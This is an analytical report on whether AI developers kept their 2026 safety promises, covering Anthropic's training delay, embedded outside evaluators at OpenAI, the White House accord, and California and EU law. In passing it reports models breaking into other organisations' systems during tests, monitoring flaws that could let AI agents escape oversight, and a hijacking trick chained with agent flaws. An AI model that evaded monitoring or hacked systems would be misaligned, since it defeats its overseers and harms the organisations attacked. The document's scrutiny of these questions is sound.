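On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The new group was roughly 2% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 in September, though many came from the teams that make its models more capable.

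No earlier promise required the delay. Anthropic had already withdrawn its implied promise to pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap listed major security improvements, but Anthropic said only that it would "aim to achieve a strong majority of them". In an essay that September, Amodei had urged the whole industry to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting in outside evaluators. The delay was therefore voluntary restraint and doesn't belong in a count of promises kept.

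Anthropic gave up its pause commitment on the argument that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Nine months later it delayed its own model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, which weakens that argument. The delay was far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared, but it suggests that a leading developer can sustain a pause of intermediate length.

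Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October that frontier training was delayed by more than a month. The disclosure was in its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company attributed the delay to protecting model weights against theft and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. Anthropic had postponed the start of a new run and had not stopped one in progress, although some headlines described a halt to training.

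Other research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, smaller experiments would make up for only some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept launching products, including updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

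A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the lost revenue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If growth continued at this rate but the delay set the whole business back six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion a quarter at the current size. The true cost is surely much smaller, because the existing models keep selling and the next one might have taken months to reach customers anyway. But even a tenth of the upper limit would exceed the value of the Pentagon contract within a quarter.

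The delay slows Anthropic, but the company's recent acceleration probably more than makes up for it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. At that pace, it could make no progress for six weeks of the year and still advance about 77% more than in a full year at the old pace. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end the gain would still be about 15%.

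WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise does not show how investors viewed the delay, because a major index was adding the shares that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

### Promises that have not fallen due

Amodei also made two new promises, neither of which has an outcome yet. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

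The 14-day rule is meant to slow the cycle in which AI models help to build their successors, but Anthropic probably loses little work to it because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If a new model made research 10% faster, Anthropic would lose about a day and a half of work during a 14-day wait, and about nine days during the 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law. The loss would grow if each new model were much better at research than the last, which is also when the rule would matter most.

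Outsiders can do little to check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The post goes a little too far in arguing that no outsider can audit any of this. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the post concedes, and employees know which model they are using. Evaluators working inside the company could also check its computing records if it let them. Both promises barely qualify for the restricted step.

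In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he also promises in passing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the commitment that the company gave up in February, except that it has no threshold, test or date. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check whether Anthropic was keeping this promise, because it depends on the company's own beliefs.

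### Dangerous incidents and worried staff

Only one of these acts is a clear case of a company keeping an expensive promise.

| Act | Did an earlier promise require it? | Who could check | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Yes | The Pentagon and Anthropic's staff, then everyone once the dispute was public | High | Kept |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and restricts its release | Yes, and perhaps a fuller halt | OpenAI's staff for the pause, anyone for the release | Medium | Kept on a loose reading |
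| Anthropic delays pre-training | No | Staff, regulators and admitted evaluators | High, but for a short time | None, because there was no promise |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve others | It is a new promise | Staff and admitted evaluators | Low for now | Not yet due |

Even so, in each case the company bore a cost it could have tried to avoid, and its reasons affect whether it will accept such a cost again.

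The safety incidents of 2026 probably had some influence. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. After that, another incident would do more damage to a company's reputation, and regulators would be less patient. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the Hugging Face attack was one of two developments that had hardened his views by September. In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

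The incidents cannot explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, since that dispute began months earlier. Anthropic's direct commercial interest in better security is another plausible reason for the later delay. A company might well delay a valuable new model until it could protect the model from theft, even if it had no concern for anyone else's safety.

Staff pressure is another possible cause. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September over the dangers of AI, and that the company's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Amodei called for a slowdown three days later. The timing is weak evidence because he may already have been writing his essay, but Anthropic has good reason to keep its researchers happy, since its revenue over the year to September was more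 than $6.6 million per employee.

Amodei says a reputation for responsibility also helps recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about such practices. If Amodei is right, the private benefit in the decision rule can be large even when customers are indifferent.

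There is less evidence that customers reward restraint. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits as a defect, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work. Some businesses may feel the same, while others may find a cautious supplier reassuring. Anthropic grew during the dispute, but its models were also improving, so its growth isn't clear evidence either way.

### Hopes for a law that binds everyone

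A company that expects regulation may accept a disadvantage now to influence the rules later. Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary steps showed his belief in five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Grande (2026) notes that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules on the same day, and that both cited their companies' voluntary pauses. A law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, because rivals would have to slow down too.

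Critics see a more self-interested reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wanted to shape the rules for its own benefit. Tech Trenches makes a similar argument about the proposals of November 2026. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a waiting period, but a new competitor would face the same burden with far less money.

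A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress gives the critics some support. After the draft leaked in October, Tech Trenches compared it with Amodei's essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's essay said that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. Anthropic said within days that it would change that part of the bill. The essay's proposals were clearly more demanding than the draft, but this doesn't prove bad faith, because a company may accept a weak bill if it thinks nothing stronger can pass.

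According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and the public is wary of the industry. This defence is less convincing because Anthropic had been promoting the leaked bill in private.

The Pentagon dispute weakens the critics' argument, though. A company that mainly wanted favours from the government would probably not have started a fight with the defence secretary and then sued the administration in two courts. Hopes for regulation may help to explain the November delay, but they don't explain the February refusal well.

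### Belief and self-interest

The remaining explanation is that the people in charge mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), who has long experience of judging corporate claims, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. That is one journalist's judgement, but it fits the Pentagon case better than the alternatives. Amodei kept the limits after the government had made doing so expensive and before the summer's incidents made caution popular.

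A sincere company may still refuse some costs. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can never fully align, and observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. In his reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, the process Amodei wants to slow.

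An executive can be sincere and still make only the sacrifices the business can survive. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the title of a June 2026 Tech Trenches blog post, summarizes the cost half of the hypothesis. The phrase is useful for prediction only if someone can tell in advance what a company can afford.

Amodei's promise to extend the delay could provide a better test in January. If the safeguards are unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose between meeting its safety standard and keeping its lead. But the company sets that standard itself, so it could also begin training on time and announce that the standard had been met.

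## Promises to admit outside evaluators

Unlike most safety promises, a promise to admit outside evaluators makes other promises easier to verify. Evaluators inside a company can check promises that the public can't, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power or Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve other models.

Admitting evaluators can therefore move many promises from the hidden step of the verifiability scale to the restricted step, or to the public step if the evaluators are free to publish. How far the promises move depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and say, and so far the companies have mostly decided that.

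### Testing models before release

The first promises of this kind were to admit government evaluators. Politico reported that by April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley in 2023 to testing before deployment had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. Their outcome is *late* at best.

Access later improved, at least at OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had worked with the American and British institutes and several private evaluators, and had given outside assessors both early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers first thought that nobody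 could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI and succeeded in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have used the method to impersonate a user on other websites.

OpenAI had good reason to want the results of government testing, so allowing it is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. But these tests examine a model, and most of the promises that outsiders can't check are about the company that built it. A government tester can find a security flaw in a model without learning how the company divides its chips or whether its managers ignored a warning.

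Private evaluators sometimes saw more, but the companies controlled what they could publish. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain the model to make it dangerous, and METR (2025) reviewed those experiments. OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow, and METR made 17 recommendations within it. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing an account of the review in October 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI, but they also approved what METR could disclose.

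Evaluators got more access to OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied and the devices they used stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently say where OpenAI had removed something.

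### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, in his essay urging the industry to slow down, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence", according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

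OpenAI gave some details ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that thieves could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise, because the company can't undo the breach and would mainly gain time to prepare its defence.

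Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

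Anthropic was quick to choose an evaluator, naming Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, in September. It was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. In mid-November TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* described OpenAI as apparently the first to act on an idea that had started at Anthropic. On this evidence, Anthropic had still not shown by early December that any evaluator was at work.

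### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

| Evaluator | Task | What it may examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Relevant code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models | OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions |
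| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

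METR can set its own priorities within the run. It has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, but the two organizations have not settled the scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report, and OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version.

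Apollo will send six people for four months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains.

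Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers would not learn what was left out.

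Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will supply only computing power, equipment and desks. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

Transluce's terms do not mention dismissal, but OpenAI hardly needs the power to dismiss an evaluator, because a short pilot ends on its own and the company can decline to arrange another. The need to be invited back had already put pressure on METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

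### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two are allowed to talk to employees.

OpenAI responds that there are no agreed standards for this kind of work yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some initial caution is reasonable with people who could leak the company's secrets. But Altman promised employee-like access without that reservation, and a new employee doesn't normally need permission to speak to a colleague.

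Three researchers whom OpenAI had fired in October were more critical. All had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigation's technical contact at OpenAI. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. They have reason to resent the company, but their criticism matches the terms that the evaluators have published. Mowshowitz adds that the firings, whether or not they were justified, may make other employees afraid to help evaluators.

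Neither pledge seems to have had a deadline, so neither has a final outcome. If the November terms turn out to be all that OpenAI offers, the promise of employee-like access will count as *revised*, with weaker terms. After Bletchley, the public learned about missing access from a newspaper five months later. In 2026, outsiders could at least see the shortfall within a day, because the evaluators had secured the right to describe their own restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

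### The White House accord

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under an accord that President Trump and six companies had signed on 29 September. OpenAI did not present the agreements as fulfilling Altman's pledge.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists their four undertakings:

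1. run internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

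The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its 308-word text does not explain how the outside assessments should work. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the Biden-era commitments had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks.

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor or appointed a committee, and neither step costs much. Only the company and its auditor will know whether the controls work. The two-factor hypothesis therefore predicts that companies will soon name auditors and appoint committees, and that any neglect will be in the controls.

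Anthropic had named Faculty as an evaluator by the end of September, and OpenAI named its four evaluators in November. When the Associated Press asked the other signatories in October, none of them named an auditor. Google referred to a post in which its chief executive said that the company tests its models appropriately, and Meta mentioned its new standards for advanced models and changes to its board. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not respond. Only a couple of weeks had passed since the signing, so the failure to name an auditor was not a breach.

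Even OpenAI's four assessments only partly match the accord. The third undertaking concerns whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. METR's second assessment would fit that best, but it is the one whose scope is still undecided. Apollo will also examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's attempts at subversion. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

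The accord is the less demanding of OpenAI's two promises, since a company could satisfy it with one fairly narrow assessment. OpenAI could cite the accord to present the same agreements as a promise kept, although they fall short of the stricter promise Altman made seventeen days before the signing.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels offer a way to compare an evaluator who has tested a chatbot for a week with one who has read a company's records for a year.

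Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more private information, less trust in the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither of these two levels is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

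Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. These contributors also know better than most people what evaluators are allowed to see.

The proposal came out ten months before OpenAI's agreements, so placing those agreements on its scale is a matter of judgement.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
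| Government tests before release | AAL-1 at most | What a model can do and whether its safeguards work |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot | AAL-1, with unusually deep access | Whether OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps |
| Transluce's six weeks | AAL-1 | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough |
| Apollo's four months and METR's study of one training run | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Whether particular models misbehaved and OpenAI missed it |
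| Employee-like access across the company | AAL-2 | Whether OpenAI keeps most of its hidden promises |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for safety commitments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute, how it makes safety decisions, and what its staff say in interviews. That access would be enough to check whether OpenAI kept its pledge of computing power. The scopes announced in November cover only models, tests and monitoring, so even if all four evaluators do excellent work, the public will probably learn nothing new about that pledge.

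For their next assessment, OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. An evaluator who could see that could judge much better whether OpenAI follows its rules for dangerous models or finds reasons to release them anyway.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety official, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". During a six-week visit, the company could therefore move on to a model that the evaluators never see.

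### What it costs to let evaluators in

The direct cost is small. Apollo's six people will work for four months, or two person-years, and a company of OpenAI's size can easily find them desks and computers. OpenAI's engineers will lose some time answering questions.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry. Reuters reports that companies have considered having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. To judge the risk, an evaluator sometimes needs the details a company most wants to hide from competitors, such as how it trains its models. Admitting evaluators therefore ranks as medium on the cost scale.

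A less obvious cost of admitting evaluators depends on what they will find. Suppose a company has made ten promises that outsiders cannot check, and each breach would cost it $50 million if it became known. Suppose also that evaluators would raise the chance of any given breach being discovered from 10% to 60%. Admitting them would raise the company's expected loss from $20 million to $120 million if it had broken four of the promises, but would add nothing if it had kept all ten.

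A company's willingness to admit outside evaluators is informative about its conduct, but only if the evaluators can examine whatever they choose. The companies most in need of inspection therefore have the strongest reason to refuse it.

Outside evaluators also benefit the company. OpenAI has described outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects in one's own work. The flaws that METR and Redwood found could have let AI agents escape monitoring inside OpenAI, and the company would presumably have paid well to learn about them. With narrow technical tests, OpenAI may well gain more than it gives up, in which case it would commission them even without a promise. Employee-like access would require it to give up much more, and OpenAI has held back on granting it.

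### Choosing what evaluators see

Selective access can make a company look better than it is even when the evaluators are honest and competent. Suppose a company has broken four of its ten promises and lets evaluators examine only six of its choosing. It will choose the six it has kept. The evaluators will truthfully report that the company kept every promise they examined, and readers may conclude that it keeps all of its promises, when it has kept only 60% of them.

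If the evaluators instead picked six at random, the chance of missing all four breaches would be only 1 in 210. Six examinations picked by the company therefore give the public very little assurance. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run matters a good deal for this reason, but so does the fact that OpenAI chose the run.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. The objection is fair, but the work was more than symbolic. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the summer pilot, whose terms were in some ways stricter than November's, though METR and Redwood had not verified the changes. OpenAI would probably have chosen less capable critics if it had wanted only the appearance of scrutiny.

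The greater danger is that people will mistake a narrow finding for a general one. If Transluce reports that OpenAI's alignment tests are sound, some readers will conclude that OpenAI is safe. Transluce's promise to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused is a good defence against this, because readers can partly see how the evidence was selected. If OpenAI refused to share compute budgets, for example, readers would learn something about the company. But evaluators may never ask for records they don't know exist.

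Outside evaluators can miss gaps in the evidence they are given. During the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing that data was missing. The omission may have been an accident, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but if they had left after two days, they would have based their report on a less complete record. They also had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read much of it, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents often left out key details or got things wrong.

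Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses them as well as who pays them. Transluce refuses payment, which matches one half of the Gujarat reform. The other half stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

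Competing companies would benefit from trustworthy evaluators as much as the public would. At a conference in November, Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and that companies lacked insight into one another's work, TheWrap reports. Evaluators who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic could compare them without passing on secrets, and might make each more willing to slow down if the other did. A rule against working at two companies at once would protect those secrets better, but it would leave each evaluator dependent on a single developer for access.

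## Legal duties on published frameworks in California and the EU

Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. A government can require a company to disclose more and can fine it for breaking its commitments. In the decision rule, a law that does both should raise the chance that outsiders notice a breach (q) and the company's loss if they do (L). California and the European Union now have such laws, and both rely on the safety frameworks that companies first published voluntarily.

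### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework must cover models a company uses only internally. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a late system card may now be illegal.

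A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also does not require the company to list its changes, so a company can give one general reason for a revision and leave readers to find the changes themselves.

Other provisions help the state learn about problems. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public does not see these reports. The law also forbids companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

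In principle, this moves some promises from the hidden step of the verifiability scale to the restricted step. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher risked losing her equity by complaining publicly about missing computing power. The law now protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that her employer is ignoring its framework. But that protection would cover a pledge of computing power only if the company had put it in the framework, and OpenAI made its pledge in a blog post.

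### The fine and the cost of a delay

California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company sells a model for a hundred days without a promised safeguard, a court could count that as one violation or as a hundred.

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million, the maximum fine, every eight minutes. A fairer comparison is between the fine and the revenue lost to a delay. The upper limit calculated earlier for Anthropic's six-week delay was $2.7 billion a quarter, and even a tenth of that would equal 270 maximum fines.

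Gallagher, of The Midas Project, also argues that the maximum fine is too low, and compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The valuation is a poor comparison, because a company deciding whether to break a promise will weigh the fine against what it would save by breaking it. Breaking a promise to publish a document saves very little, so a $1 million fine could be enough to matter. However, the fine is then most likely to influence companies on promises they mostly keep already.

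The law might at least make companies publish on time more often, although SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 seems to have been late even with the law in force.

A court ruling that a company had broken its safety promises would alarm customers and investors more than a complaint from a campaign group would. L could therefore rise by much more than the $1 million fine, though nobody knows by how much.

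### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Signatories must send every framework update, with reasons for the change, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to Zhu, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires companies to identify each commitment they change. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

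Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaking a promise. A company that departed from its framework could argue that it had met the Act's requirements by other means.

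The hypothetical pause promise from the discussion of the decision rule shows what fines of these sizes might do. The table adds each fine to the $1,500 million the company would lose if outsiders noticed a breach. The chance that they would notice is 90%. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Fine for a breach | Keep the promise | Break it (expected loss) | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
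| None | 1,800 | 1,350 | 300 |
| 1 (California's maximum for one violation) | 1,800 | 1,350.9 | 300 |
| 600 (EU maximum for this company) | 1,800 | 1,890 | 300 |

California's fine makes no practical difference. The European fine makes breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it, but the company still loses least by rewriting the promise. Even a large fine for breaches therefore can't make a company keep an expensive promise that it is free to withdraw.

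California's law probably leaves a company freer to weaken its framework than the EU's does. In California the company has to publish a justification, which is a small burden. In the EU the AI Office can ask whether the weaker text still meets the Code's criteria, and if it does not, the change itself could lead to a fine. That would make weakening a framework much more expensive, provided the AI Office is willing to challenge a company's judgement. The Commission's power to fine is too new for anyone to know whether the AI Office is willing to do so.

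### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

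The dispute is over when the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and says it meant to require them only if the model also shows long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both examined the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

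OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a policy, because a model that can hack but needs constant direction has fewer chances to misuse its skill on its own. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If a duty begins only when a model has an ability the company cannot reliably measure, the company can nearly always claim that the duty has not begun.

If The Midas Project reads the wording correctly, OpenAI broke its promise. Under OpenAI's looser reading, the outcome is *unverifiable* because nobody could establish how autonomous the model was. This report gives the looser reading the benefit of the doubt, as it did with the White House commitments, but the case shows how much a company can gain from unclear drafting.

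Under SB 53, this disagreement is about a possible legal violation, but the law provides no quick way to settle it. Only the attorney general can bring a case. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model goes on sale, and by the time a court could rule, the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

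### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over safety on 16 November 2026, but it relied on laws much older than SB 53. The suit concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the section of its Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide for companies' compliance staff, also says the case does not depend on an AI statute. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and a breach of another statute can count as one.

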